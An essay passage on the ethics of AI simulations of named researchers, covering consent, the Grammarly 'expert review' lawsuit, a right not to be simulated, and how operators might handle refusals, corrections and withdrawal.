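Researchers also have a claim over the use of their own names. In August 2025, the writing service Grammarly launched "expert review", a tool that gave subscribers AI-generated feedback under the names of well-known authors and academics. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* found no sign that the company had asked any of them. Hiltzik's (2026) *Why an AI firm known for fighting plagiarism has real authors in a fury* reports that users had to click for more detail to learn that the experts' published work had only "inspired" the advice. In March 2026, the journalist Julia Angwin sued, and Grammarly withdrew the tool.

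Angwin says the edits under her name made sentences worse. According to Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature*, her case relies on New York and California laws against using a person's name commercially without consent, and she says at least 25 states have similar laws. These laws might not help a researcher if a laboratory consults the simulation privately and never advertises it. The ethical objection applies even without a sale, because if a simulated Soares approves a dangerous plan, people inside the laboratory may believe that the real Soares would have approved it too.

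Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, discusses a similar case from *Star Trek*. An engineer, Geordi La Forge, has the ship's computer simulate another engineer, Leah Brahms, from her technical records to help him with an engineering problem. Using her professional work for that purpose seems legitimate. But the simulation also gives answers and shows feelings that the real Brahms never chose or authorised, and she is angry when she finds out. Young argues for a presumptive right not to be simulated without permission. On this view, people who have been given access to someone's record still need permission to turn it into a character they can question.

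A laboratory should ask researchers for consent before simulating them, and tell them who will run the copy, which questions it will answer and what will depend on the answers. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm include consent among five conditions that together would make a digital duplicate permissible. The others are some positive value, transparency, steps to limit harm, and a suitable context. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes backing these conditions with enforceable legal rights. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) argues that such copies should be tools for specific contexts, and that the ethical demands vary with the context. A researcher who agrees to let students question a copy hasn't also agreed to let it help decide whether a company releases a model.

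Some researchers will refuse to be simulated. The operator should publish how many declined and, with their permission, their reasons, so that readers can judge how far the refusals have skewed the panel. It can also ask each of them to suggest someone with similar views. If nobody will take the place, a model can summarise the published arguments with citations, as any student might, without simulating their author.

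Young's right is presumptive, so high enough stakes might override a refusal. But the laboratory would have to show that it needed this particular person's simulated judgement and that their published arguments wouldn't be enough. That would be very hard, since nobody can yet show whose judgement about alignment is best.

Researchers who agree to be simulated may still find that their copies write things they wouldn't. They should be able to read the answers attributed to them and attach corrections. The operator should keep the original answer alongside each correction, so that a researcher can't delete a faithful answer because it is embarrassing. But if 1,000 copies each write 20 pages a day, a researcher who reads 100 pages a day would need 200 days to check one day's output. The operator could therefore put the researcher's name only on answers that the researcher has approved, and describe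 the rest as the output of a model prompted with that person's writing.

People also change their minds about taking part, or about alignment itself, after a copy is made. A researcher who wants to withdraw should be able to stop further use, but that may be hard to enforce. Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, points out that someone could interview a copy at length and train a new one on its answers. He also worries that whoever hosts a copy controls how it changes, and can make it support ideas that the original person opposed. He mostly writes about copies of the dead, but this worry applies to the living as well. It would help if permission expired with each major update to the model, so that the operator had to ask again.

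A change of view about alignment is more awkward. If Soares became an optimist next year, a copy built from his earlier writing would keep warning people in his name. He should be able to have the operator label the copy with a date or retire it. The operator might still want the warnings, perhaps suspecting that he changed his mind because of a new employer or new friends rather than a better argument. But it doesn't need the copy for that, since his old essays would still be available.
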